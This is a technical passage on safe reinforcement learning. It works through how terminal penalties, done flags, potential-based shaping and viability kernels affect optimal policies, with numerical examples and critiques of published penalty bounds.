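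Designers can't calculate V(start) from the relabelled records, because those records no longer contain the true value of the flagged action. They can still bound the loss from flagging the shortcut. No route in the house is worth more than the 10 points at the goal, so the loss is at most 10.84 per episode. If that is tolerable, they can leave a doubtful flag in place; otherwise, someone needs to find out what really follows the flagged action.

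### Potential-based shaping

Some edits to the reward never change the optimal policies. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Careless shaping can change the task. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, which share its title, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. If the designers add 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. Without discounting, the bicycle then does better by going back and forth forever than by arriving. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which an agent with a similar reward drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

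The remedy is to charge for moves away from the goal as well. The designers choose a potential Φ, any function that assigns a number to each state, and add to every step the reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each state closer to the goal, shaping adds 3 points for a move forward and subtracts 3 for a move back. The round trip therefore still loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

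The general proof also starts from the Bellman equation. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ], with the maximum over a′.

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, and its solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The argument doesn't depend on where the actions lead, so the guarantee holds under any dynamics.

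Unlike potential-based shaping, terminal relabelling is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, because it changes the dynamics. Under shaping, the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving. A relabelled transition ends the episode instead of reaching its true next state, so nothing later can offset the change. Shaping with any potential Φ keeps the robot's shortcut 6.84 points ahead of the long way at c = 3, while relabelling with k = −5 puts it 4.16 points behind.

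The effect of a given k also depends on the environment. With k = −1, the robot protects the vase because the long way is worth −0.84. If someone moves a cupboard so that the long way takes five moves, its value falls to −3 + 0.9 × (−0.84) = −3.76, and the robot breaks the vase. A potential would need no adjustment for the new floor plan, but it couldn't have protected the vase in the old one, because it always preserves the original optimal policy. It therefore can't serve as a safety measure when that policy is unsafe.

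*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any change of reward that isn't potential-based can make the agent's policy suboptimal in some environment. If the environment is known, more changes are safe. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them for fixed dynamics. A new reward R₂ keeps the same optimal actions as the old one if and only if there is a function Ψ on states such that

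E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action,

with equality exactly when a was optimal under the old reward. Ψ plays the part of the new value function. This permits, for example, any reduction in the reward of an action that was never optimal, which is also why flagging such an action can be harmless.

The same test works on the robot's relabelled problem if k replaces the left-hand side for the flagged action. The shortcut was optimal at c = 3, so equality requires Ψ(start) = k = −5. The long way is worth −0.84, which is more than −5, so the test fails and the shortcut is no longer optimal. Checking a proposed Ψ takes one comparison per state-action pair and no further training. The test is stricter than necessary for an agent with a fixed start, because it also covers states the agent never visits.

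Skalse and colleagues also show that two reward functions can give every action the same value in one environment and yet have completely different expected rewards wherever a second environment's dynamics differ. They are mainly concerned with rewards learned in simulation and then used in the real world. Terminal relabelling makes the same kind of change to the dynamics at each flagged action, since the step from the start to "end" was impossible in the original house. The original rewards therefore give no information about k, and the designers have to get it from somewhere else.

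### Shaping and relabelling together

Many training programs use both edits, and they can interfere with each other where an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode that ends in state s_N after N steps. All the potentials in between cancel, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. The final term depends on where the episode ends, so it can change the optimal policy. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states one step away. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Their shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

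The solution is to set Φ to zero at whichever state ends the episode. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward of the last step to zero, but this doesn't work, because differences between the potentials of the states just before the end can still distort the choice. If a time limit cuts off the episode but the training target still includes γV(s′), s′ should keep its usual potential, because its learned value already has Φ(s′) subtracted from it.

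A potential learned from data isn't guaranteed to be zero at terminal states, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that designers must impose this condition explicitly. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps non-zero potentials at terminal states, giving up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same for faster learning.

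A flagged transition ends the episode in the state "end", not in the state the robot would really have entered. Suppose the designers choose k = −5 and use the original optimal values as potentials, so that Φ(start) = 6 and Φ(halfway) = 10 at c = 3. The shaped value of the long way is then −0.84 − 6 = −6.84. The table shows three ways to record the flagged step.

| Reward recorded for breaking the vase | Value | Optimal first move |
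|---|---|---|
| k + γ × 0 − Φ(start), with zero potential at "end" | −11 | long way |
| k + γΦ(halfway) − Φ(start), with the potential of the true next state | −2 | breaks the vase |
| k alone, written over the shaped reward | −5 | breaks the vase |

Only the first is correct. The second adds 9 points to k, because the program rewards the robot for progress towards a goal that the edited episode never reaches. The third leaves out the 6 points that shaping has subtracted from the long way. In both faulty versions k = −5 passes the test against −0.84, so the designers would find the mistake only by checking the rewards that the algorithm receives. The simplest safeguard is to relabel first and then shape the edited records, with Φ(end) = 0.

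Correct shaping can produce rewards that look wrong in the logs. *Reward Machines* (2020) shapes a task in which an agent must deliver coffee without breaking decorations, and breaking one ends the episode. With terminal potentials at zero and γ = 0.9, the agent receives +0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee. This gives the agent no reason to prefer breaking a decoration to wandering around forever without the coffee, which earns a shaping reward of 0.09 per step, for a discounted total of 0.9. Both are worth nothing in the original task. Designers can't remove the bonus by giving bad endings a different potential from good ones, because the guarantee that optimal policies are preserved requires all terminal states to have the same potential. To make breaking a decoration worse than wandering around, they have to use k.

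## Setting the penalty when failure is avoidable but may come late

The condition for keeping the constrained optimum required every state to have an unflagged action, but in many tasks some states don't have one. Thomas and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching a pedestrian. One can still stop in time, but the other is moving so fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. The second car's state is irrecoverable, meaning that no flag applies to it yet but every course of action from it ends in a flagged transition.

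Designers can usually write a rule that detects a collision, but it is much harder to write one that detects when a collision has become unavoidable. That moment depends on how the car brakes at each speed and on each surface, which the agent often has to learn for itself. The agent therefore receives the penalty at the collision, several steps after the action that made it unavoidable.

### How a delay weakens the penalty

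Suppose a car earns 1 point per step at a speed from which it can always stop, and 2 points per step at full speed. With γ = 0.9, driving slowly forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the car goes to full speed, an unavoidable collision ends the episode after T steps with a terminal reward of k, so that choice is worth 20(1 − 0.9ᵀ) + 0.9ᵀk.

| Steps before the crash, T | Reward collected first | Weight on k | Slow driving is better if k is below |
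|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.19 | 0.59 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 13.03 | 0.35 | −8.68 |
| 20 | 17.57 | 0.12 | −62.3 |

A longer delay lets the car collect more reward before the crash, and discounting shrinks the penalty. At T = 10, the optimal policy still crashes even with a terminal reward of −5, because speeding is worth about 11.3.

The problem is smaller for an agent that discounts less. At γ = 0.99, slow driving is worth 100 and twenty steps at full speed earn only 36.4, so even k = 0 is low enough.

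### A bound that needs only the range of rewards

Thomas and colleagues wanted a penalty that works even when nobody knows which states are irrecoverable. Their bound on C, the penalty per step in the self-loop described earlier, depends on the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, r_min and r_max, the discount factor γ, and H, the largest number of steps that can pass between an unsafe action and the violation. An action is unsafe if it leads directly to a violation or into an irrecoverable state.

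The derivation compares the best possible future after an unsafe action with the worst possible future after a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most r_max on each of the first H steps, and it gets −C on every step after that. (An earlier violation would only lower the total, since −C is below r_max.) The sum is

[ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever. Even if it earns the lowest reward on every step, its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The unsafe action is therefore always worse if

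r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min,

and solving for C gives the bound:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With any such C, every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe action in the same state, so an agent that starts in a safe state and acts optimally never commits a violation. The edit doesn't change the rewards along safe paths, so the same policy is also optimal in the constrained problem.

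Thomas and colleagues make a small counting error in their published argument. They define the delay by counting from the irrecoverable state, but their proof counts from the action that leads there, one step earlier. Designers who measure the delay from the state should add one to it before using the formula, though the correction barely matters at γ = 0.99.

### Why the bound is loose for the robot

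For the robot with c = 3, r_max is 10, r_min is −3 and γ is 0.9. The vase breaks on the flagged step, so H = 1. The bound on the per-step penalty is C > 13/0.9 − 10 = 4.44, which gives a total reward of about −44.4 from the moment the vase is broken. The equivalent one-off terminal reward is k = −3 − 0.9 × 44.4 = −43. The exact threshold is −0.84.

The gap of about 42 points comes from two pessimistic assumptions. The bound assumes that the safe robot loses 3 points per step forever, which is worth −30, but the robot reaches the goal and ends up with −0.84. This accounts for 29.16 points. The bound also assumes that the flagged step could earn 10 points, the reward for reaching the goal, but it earns −3. This accounts for the other 13 points.

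The same formula can also be exact. If 1 and 2 are the only rewards the car can earn, the bound at H = 10 is 0.868 per step, or −8.68 in total. This matches the table because the safe car earns the minimum forever and the doomed car earns the maximum until it crashes. But if the designers add a parking brake that gives 0 points per step, r_min falls to 0 and the total becomes −37.4, even though no optimal policy would use the brake. The bound depends on the most extreme rewards anywhere in the task, so removing a rare outlier from the reward function can greatly reduce the required penalty.

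The delay enters through the factor 1/γᴴ. With the robot's reward range, the bound grows as follows:

| γ | H | 1/γᴴ | C per step must exceed | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 4.44 | −44.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.87 | 27.3 | −273 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 194 | 2,512 | about −25,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 3.13 | −313 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1.11 | 4.37 | −437 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1.65 | 11.5 | −1,149 |

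For short delays, the total penalty is larger at γ = 0.99, because losing 3 points per step forever gives a discounted total of 300 instead of 30. For long delays, the exponential factor dominates, and the agent that discounts more needs the larger penalty.

Without discounting, a late penalty counts in full, so it only has to outweigh the rewards that the agent can collect first, and its required size grows only linearly with the delay. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a penalty of (r_min − r_max) × D for deterministic tasks that must eventually end, where D is the longest time that any policy that eventually finishes can take to finish. For the robot, that is −13 × 4 = −52.

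### An algorithm that looks a few steps ahead

Thomas and colleagues combine this penalty with the short simulated runs mentioned earlier, in an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). They assume that looking a short way ahead is often enough, since a car, for example, never needs to plan further ahead than the time it takes to stop.

SMBPO repeats the same cycle for each episode:

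1. The agent runs one episode in the real environment and stores the steps.
2. The algorithm refits an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next state and reward.
3. It takes the lowest and highest rewards seen so far and recomputes C from the bound.
4. It starts short simulated runs of H steps from states in the real data, picking one network at random for each step.
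5. It trains the value estimates and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated steps. If a step leads to a violation, the future value in the training target is −C/(1 − γ).

Nobody knows the true longest delay, so the designers have to guess H. If they choose it too small, the bound may not hold and the simulated runs may stop before the crash. If they choose it too large, the model's errors accumulate, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Thomas and colleagues tried H values of 5 and 10 and found 10 slightly better.

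The bound concerns exact values in the true environment, and a learned model is never exact. To cover this case, they analyse a model that predicts a set of possible next states instead of one. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. They then compute pessimistic values by replacing the future term in the Bellman equation with the worst case over the set:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × the smallest V(s′) over the predicted set.

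If the model is calibrated, an action's pessimistic value never exceeds its true value. The bound on C keeps the true value of every unsafe action below r_min/(1 − γ), so the pessimistic values of unsafe actions are below this threshold too. If any action in a state has a pessimistic value at or above the threshold, the action with the highest pessimistic value in that state must therefore be safe.

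For the robot, the line is at −30. With an accurate model, the long way has a value of −0.84, well above the line. But suppose the model's possible outcomes for the first move of the long way also include breaking a vase. The pessimistic value of that move is then about −43, the same as the shortcut's. Neither action reaches the line, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the robot's choice. Thomas and colleagues expect the same problem far from the training data, where a calibrated model has to predict large sets of possible next states.

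The implemented algorithm departs from this analysis by averaging over the networks' predictions instead of taking the worst one, because taking the worst proved too conservative and hampered exploration. The predictions of a handful of networks also aren't guaranteed to include the true next state. The theorem therefore supports the design, but the evidence for the algorithm as implemented is experimental.

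### What the experiments found

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward, with a small deduction for large actions. Falling over counts as a violation for the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. Cheetah-no-flip, a two-legged runner, commits a violation if its head touches the ground. The researchers removed the usual alive bonus from the reward because it would have discouraged falling even without a penalty.

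They ran each algorithm with five random seeds at γ = 0.99 and plotted return against the total number of violations during training. The comparison included four model-free methods, which learn without a model of the environment:

- Recovery RL, which hands control to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger.
- Lagrangian relaxation, which adjusts the weight on a risk constraint during training.
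- SQRL, which uses a similar constraint and also rejects actions that its risk estimate rates as too dangerous.
- RCPO, which subtracts an estimate of risk from the reward.

SMBPO reached similar or better returns than these methods with far fewer violations. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because algorithms with a learned model usually need less real experience and so have fewer chances to fall while learning.

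The comparison with MBPO, the algorithm that SMBPO extends, is more informative. MBPO is the same as SMBPO with C = 0, so a fall still ends the episode but adds no penalty. It learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations. Thomas and colleagues also fixed C at several values by hand. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward, which is an effect on training, not on the optimal policy. The evidence therefore supports adding a penalty over using only a done flag, at least on four robots that fail soon after they lose their balance. The experiments didn't cover the long delays for which the bound becomes extreme. Single runs of the method also took up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

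### Bringing the penalty forward

Designers can reduce the effect of the delay by lowering the reward before the violation happens. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) keeps the bound on C with H = 10 and adds a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability q of a future violation. The method multiplies positive rewards by 1 − λq and negative rewards by λq, where λ is an adjustable factor. With λ = 1 and q = 0.8, the speeding car would earn 0.4 points per step before the collision instead of 2.

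They compared the method with six others on seven tasks, including a drone that has to stay inside a boundary and a robot hand that crushes an egg if it presses too hard. One of the six was the plain penalty from the bound, with no safety critic. The new method had the best return and failure rate in two tasks. In the other five, it either failed much less often with comparable returns or got higher returns with a failure rate close to the best. The right balance depended on the task, and a more aggressive setting improved results for a two-legged walker but worsened them for Ant.

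The edit also changes rewards on safe paths. When q is close to zero, a negative reward almost disappears, so a robot far from any vase would lose almost nothing for each move instead of 3 points. Its best route under the edited rewards may then differ from the one in the constrained problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) uses a simpler edit, subtracting λ times the predicted probability of failure from every reward. It derives a lower limit for λ much as Thomas and colleagues do for C, by comparing the best unsafe run with the worst safe run of the same length.

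### The viability kernel

In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. An irrecoverable state is outside the kernel but is not yet a failure. An agent inside the kernel can stay there indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within a finite time.

Massiani and colleagues use this set to prove the theorem mentioned earlier, that some finite penalty always makes the optimal policies both safe and optimal for the constrained problem. They call the resulting values a safe value function. Let T be the longest time to failure from any state outside the kernel, p the penalty on failure, and R_out the highest reward available outside the kernel. From a doomed state, the agent's return is at most

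R_out(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − pγᵀ.

Raising p lowers this limit without bound, but the value inside the kernel never falls below the constrained value, because the agent can always follow a safe policy there that avoids the penalty. Once p passes some finite threshold, leaving the kernel is therefore worse than staying, from any state inside it. Raising p further lowers values outside the kernel but doesn't change the values inside it or the best safe policy, so in theory no penalty is too large.

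The formula for a sufficient threshold p* is more detailed than the bound on C:

p* = [ R_out(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_low ] / γᵀ.

R_leave is the highest reward for any action that leaves the kernel or takes place outside it. R_stay is the lowest reward for any action that keeps the agent inside, and V_low is the lowest constrained value of any state in the kernel. For the robot at c = 3, failure is immediate, so T = 0. If the state with the broken vase gives no reward of its own, the threshold is 3/0.9 + 0.84 = 4.17 for a penalty applied once. The bound of Thomas and colleagues requires a penalty of 4.44 on every step forever.

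Most of the improvement comes from using V_low, which is −0.84, instead of the −30 in the simpler bound. But V_low is the value of a problem that the designers haven't solved yet, so they usually can't calculate this threshold in advance. The simpler bound on C requires only the reward range and a guess at the delay, so it is easier to use but much more conservative.

Both results require a limit on how long a doomed agent can postpone failure. Without one, γᵀ could be arbitrarily close to zero, and no single penalty would be large enough for every irrecoverable state. A deterministic problem with finitely many states always has such a limit, because a doomed agent can't revisit a state. If it could, it could repeat the loop forever and never fail. The delay therefore can't exceed the number of irrecoverable states.

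Smooth mathematical models often have no such limit. In one standard model of walking, a robot can be certain to fall and still take infinitely many steps first. In a model of landing honeybees, the bees slow down so gradually that they never touch the surface. Real bees land because they extend their legs, and Massiani and colleagues argue that real failures also come within a bounded time, even where the equations set no bound.

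Both results also assume deterministic dynamics. Massiani and colleagues show by counterexample that their theorem need not hold for tasks that tolerate some risk of failure.

### How the rewards and the discount affect the threshold

An example from Massiani and colleagues shows that changing the discount rate can have opposite effects. A robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it loses nothing. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time. If the robot drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while falling and then breaks. Time is continuous, and a reward at time t is weighted by e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ means less discounting.

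With τ = 1, the penalty has to exceed 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit and 295 if it takes 5. For the 1-unit fall, the required penalty rises to about 59 at τ = 0.2, because the robot heavily discounts the moment when it breaks. At τ = 10 it is 5.4, slightly more than at τ = 1, because the robot gives more weight to the negative rewards for crossing the shelf. Raising the discount factor to give a late penalty more weight can therefore increase the penalty required if ordinary rewards are negative.

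Their other example is a simplified satellite that fails if it falls too low or drifts out of radio range. They used γ = 0.6 and compared several reward functions for keeping it near a target altitude:

- With 1 point for resting exactly at the target and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough, because a doomed satellite can't earn the reward.
- With 1 point for being near the target altitude at any speed, the penalty has to be about 111. A satellite on its way to a crash can collect points as it passes through.
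- With a cost for high speed and for using the thruster, the penalty has to be about 136. Some satellites that could still be saved must pay these costs to recover.

The designers can therefore often lower the required penalty by changing the reward for the task. Adding reward inside the kernel, or subtracting it outside, never raises the required penalty. Rewarding the car for speed does raise it, because the reward is then highest in the states from which the car can't stop.

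Massiani and colleagues also advise penalising the earliest sign of failure. If two doomed states always occur in sequence, a penalty on the earlier one is discounted less. The car's designers could flag any speed from which it can't stop within the distance it can see. If a collision would come fifty steps after the car accelerates, penalising the acceleration instead removes the factor of 194 by which discounting shrinks the penalty at γ = 0.9. However, the flag is less accurate, because a cautious estimate of the braking distance means that some safe speeds are flagged too.

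Designers can find the point of no return by setting every ordinary reward to zero and penalising only failure. The optimal value is then zero inside the kernel and negative outside it. These values resemble the dead-end values that Fatemi and colleagues learned from hospital records. With discounting, the difference between values inside and outside the kernel can be tiny. In the satellite example with a penalty of 1, the cut-off had to lie between −0.0054 and 0. An exact calculation can separate such values, but a small error in a learned estimate could make a doomed state look safe.

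The theorem places no upper limit on the penalty, but Massiani and colleagues warn against an enormous one. In practice, programs approximate values numerically, and a very large penalty can make that calculation badly conditioned, so small errors in one place cause large errors in another. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best and point to methods that start with a modest penalty and adjust it repeatedly.

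### Policies that always keep some randomness

SMBPO builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, so its optimal policy differs from the ordinary one. The objective includes the policy's entropy, a measure of that randomness, multiplied by a temperature α. The best policy under this objective gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty then reproduces the constrained solution exactly.

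The effect is easy to calculate for the robot because it has only one choice. At c = 3, the probability that it breaks the vase is 1/(1 + e^((−0.84 − k)/α)). With α = 1 and k = −1, this is 46%, even though k is below the exact threshold. With the same α and k = −5, it falls to 1.5%. Reducing it to 0.1% requires k = −7.75 at α = 1 and k = −35.4 at α = 5.

Their general theorem is that, for any small probability δ, a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action below δ and brings the policy as close as desired to the constrained one. The most likely action in every viable state is also safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value. An engineer can therefore train the robot with randomness, then deploy it so that it always takes its most likely action. This protects the vase after training, but the robot still acts at random while it learns.

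A fixed penalty eventually becomes too small as the temperature rises. But entropy can also help if the penalty is large enough to make unsafe actions very unlikely. States near the edge of the kernel then have fewer usable actions and therefore a smaller entropy bonus, so the agent tends to avoid them.

In one experiment, a pendulum earned more for leaning towards an angle that its motor couldn't hold, but received a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90 degrees. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances in tests. The same happened with Hopper and a penalty of 500, but in some training runs at high temperatures the robot just stood still and collected its reward for staying healthy. The extra caution can therefore prevent the agent from doing the task at all. The required penalty also still grows exponentially with the delay if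 it is applied only at the failure itself.

### Learning the safe set without a penalty

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this exponential growth by learning which states are viable instead of assigning a value to failure. It starts with all states that are safe now, then keeps those from which some policy can stay safe for one more step, then for two, and so on. Each set lies inside the one before, and under the paper's assumptions they shrink towards the viability kernel. If a car can put off a crash for 14 steps but not 15, its state is in the 14-step set but not the 15-step set. The training label is always yes or no, so its scale doesn't depend on the horizon. By comparison, a penalty discounted over 50 steps at γ = 0.9 shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size.

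Two other papers change the definition of the kernel to allow for uncertainty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that some policy stay safe with high probability over a fixed number of steps, and it replaces an action that fails this test with the closest one that passes. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a state belongs to the kernel only if the agent can avoid failure forever against any disturbance an adversary could choose. On an icy road, the strict kernel may exclude every state in which the car is moving, while the probabilistic kernel still includes states in which it moves slowly.

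## Setting the penalty when accidents cannot be ruled out

The penalty thresholds in Thomas et al. and Massiani et al. apply to deterministic environments, where a policy either leads to an accident or doesn't. In many tasks, an action is harmless on most runs but leads to a flagged transition on a few. The terminal reward is then weighted by the probability of an accident, so an optimal agent takes a risk whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss.

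### What a given terminal reward makes the robot accept

Suppose moves are free (c = 0) and the robot's shortcut is usually harmless, but its first move breaks the vase with probability p. The designers flag only the runs in which the vase breaks. The shortcut is then worth (1 − p) × 9 + pk, while the long way carries no risk and is worth 7.29. The robot prefers the long way only if

k < (7.29 − (1 − p) × 9)/p, which simplifies to k < 9 − 1.71/p.

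| Probability of an accident, p | The long way is better if k is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.29 |
| 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −25.2 |
| 0.01 | −162 |
| 0.001 | −1,701 |

The first row is the earlier case in which the shortcut always breaks the vase. For rare accidents, the required penalty grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so a done flag with k = 0 stops the robot from taking the shortcut only if more than 19% of its trips would end in an accident.

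By the same formula, the robot accepts the risk of the shortcut whenever p is below 1.71/(9 − k), which is 1.6% at k = −100 and 0.17% at k = −1,000. Designers who can say how many points a vase is worth can use this to choose k. If breaking a vase should count as a loss of 50 points, k should be 9 − 50 = −41, because the real robot still earns 9 points by reaching the goal after breaking the vase, and k has to include them. The robot then takes the shortcut if the risk is below 3.4%. A lower k would make it give up more than 50 points in detours for each vase it saves.

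*SafeAdapt* flags the action instead of the outcome, which removes the factor of 1/p. Every record of the shortcut would then end with k, including those without an accident, and any k below 7.29 would keep the robot on the long way. But the algorithm would treat an action with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident the same as one that always causes an accident.

### When the robot stops moving

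Now suppose the long way is the only route, and its first move has a 1% chance of breaking a vase. The route is worth 0.99 × 7.29 + 0.01k, or about 7.22 + 0.01k. Standing still is worth 0, since moves carry no penalty and the robot doesn't have to finish. If k is below about −722, the optimal policy is to stand still forever.

If the robot can also take a shortcut with a 5% risk, it takes the long way only when k is between about −722 and −33. Above that range it takes the shortcut, and below it the robot stands still. Penalizing idleness lowers the bottom of this range. If the robot loses 3 points per step, even when standing still, idling is worth −30 and the robot keeps taking the long way until k falls below about −2,900.

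This is consistent with the deterministic theorem, in which a larger penalty never does harm. There, the intended policy carries no risk, so it never incurs the penalty and its value doesn't depend on k. When the only route carries a 1% risk, the only riskless policy is to stand still. That makes standing still the solution of the constrained problem, and a large penalty leads the agent to it. The constraint is wrong, because designers who want parcels delivered don't want the agent to avoid every flagged transition even if that means delivering nothing.

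Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to random disturbances if there is a set of safe states that the agent can start in and stay in, whatever the disturbances. If no such set exists, they expect that penalizing failure will harm performance, and they recommend a limit on risk instead.

Even when a riskless policy exists, rare accidents make the required penalty large. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models an AI agent and a human overseer with costs for asking and for overseeing, derives a sufficient penalty under the condition that every unsafe policy has an accident with probability at least η. The penalty must exceed

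(cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ)η).

With a combined cost of 0.2 per step and γ = 0.9, this is 200 if η is 0.01 and 2,000 if η is 0.001. The condition is hard to meet when policies can randomise, because a policy that takes a risky action on one trip in a million has a tiny accident rate, and no fixed η covers every such policy. The condition isn't necessary for the robot, because the value of any random choice between two routes lies between the values of the routes. A penalty that makes the risky route worse than the safe one therefore also makes every mixture of the two worse than the safe route.

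If every policy carries some risk, including standing still, a very large penalty makes the agent try to minimise accidents and almost ignore the task. Discounting can also make it accept a higher risk of an accident if the accident would happen later. With γ = 0.9, a 2% chance of an accident ten moves later counts the same as a 0.7% chance now, so the agent chooses it over an immediate 1% chance, although this leads to twice as many accidents.

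### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this distortion by working without discounting. They call a policy safe if, from every state, it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe terminal state, so a safe policy may still have accidents. They look for the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe regardless of the task rewards, which they call the Minmax penalty.

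They also assume that a policy which never reaches a terminal state has an unboundedly bad return. This rules out standing still forever as the robot's best response to a large penalty. The assumption fails if the robot receives no negative reward for waiting.

Their formula uses two properties of the environment:

- The diameter D is the longest finishing time from their deterministic formula, now taken as an expected value.
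- The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, find the state in which their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

With ordinary rewards between r_min and r_max, the Minmax penalty is

k = min{ r_min, (r_min − r_max) × D/C }.

The reasoning behind the second term resembles the calculation for the robot. A policy that takes more risk than the safest one can gain at most about (r_max − r_min) × D in ordinary rewards. In the state where the two policies differ most, the riskier one's accident probability is higher by at least C. If |k| × C is larger than the possible gain, the extra risk isn't worth taking. The factor 1/C plays the same role as 1/p for the shortcut.

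Their main example, which they call a chain walk, adds a probability q of slipping to the task described earlier, in which the goal is two moves away, an unsafe state is one move away, and the agent loses 1 point per move. At the start, the first action leads to a middle state with probability 1 − q and to the unsafe state with probability q. The second action reverses these probabilities. From the middle state, either action reaches the goal with probability 1 − q and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.

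Without slips, D = 2 and C = 1. The highest reward is 0, which the agent receives after the end, so the formula gives (−1 − 0) × 2/1 = −2, exactly the threshold. At q = 0.25, the two actions end safely with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so C = 0.5. D is still 2, so the formula gives −4.

The exact threshold at q = 0.25 takes a few lines. The agent needs 1/0.75 = 1.33 moves on average to get from the middle state to the goal. Including the first move, a safe run costs 2.33 points, so the two actions are worth

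first action: 0.25k − 0.75 × 2.33 = 0.25k − 1.75

second action: 0.75k − 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.75k − 0.58.

The first action is better if k is below −2.33. A penalty based on the diameter alone, −2, would be too small, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out. But −4 is larger than necessary. Even the safest policy ends in the unsafe state on a quarter of its runs, and no penalty can reduce that fraction.

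### Which parts of the theory hold

Under the 2023 theorem, whatever the task rewards, all optimal policies are safe if the terminal reward is below the formula's value and unsafe if it is above that value.

The second half is false. In the chain walk at q = 0.25, k = −3 is above −4 but below −2.33, so the optimal policy is safe. The error grows with the reward for reaching the goal. Suppose the agent never slips and receives 10 points for entering the goal. The formula gives (−1 − 10) × 2 = −22, but the agent now earns −1 + 10 = 9 by going to the goal, so any k below 9 is enough, including k = 0. Raising the goal reward makes the safe route more attractive, but it also raises r_max, so the formula gives a larger penalty.

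The definition of controllability also needs correcting. In the chain walk, both actions in the middle state have the same effect, so two policies that differ only there are equally safe. This makes C equal to 0 and the formula undefined. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this in their example by counting only two "relevant" policies, but the general definition includes every pair. Taking the minimum only over pairs that differ in safety fixes the problem. If r_min is at most 0 and r_max is at least 0, the argument about extra risk then still works, so the first half of the theorem holds.

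But the formula can be very conservative. Suppose c = 3, there is no discounting, and the robot's shortcut has a 1% chance of an accident on its first move. The long way has a return of 10 − 9 = 1 and the shortcut has an expected return of 0.99 × 7 + 0.01k, so the exact threshold is −593. The formula, with D = 4 and C = 0.01, gives −13 × 4/0.01 = −5,200.

The same group's later claims are weaker. In a 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give only lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty, derived from the diameter and controllability. They also report that calculating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method for large problems is unlikely to exist. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the method mainly as a practical algorithm. Its abstract describes a simple way to learn a penalty and makes no claim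 about an exact threshold.

### Learning the penalty during training

The algorithm uses the running estimate described earlier, the lowest value seen so far minus the highest, because (r_min − r_max) × D is the lowest possible return minus the highest. It doesn't estimate D or C. The 2026 version uses the same rule. It works with any base algorithm that estimates state values and has no new settings to tune.

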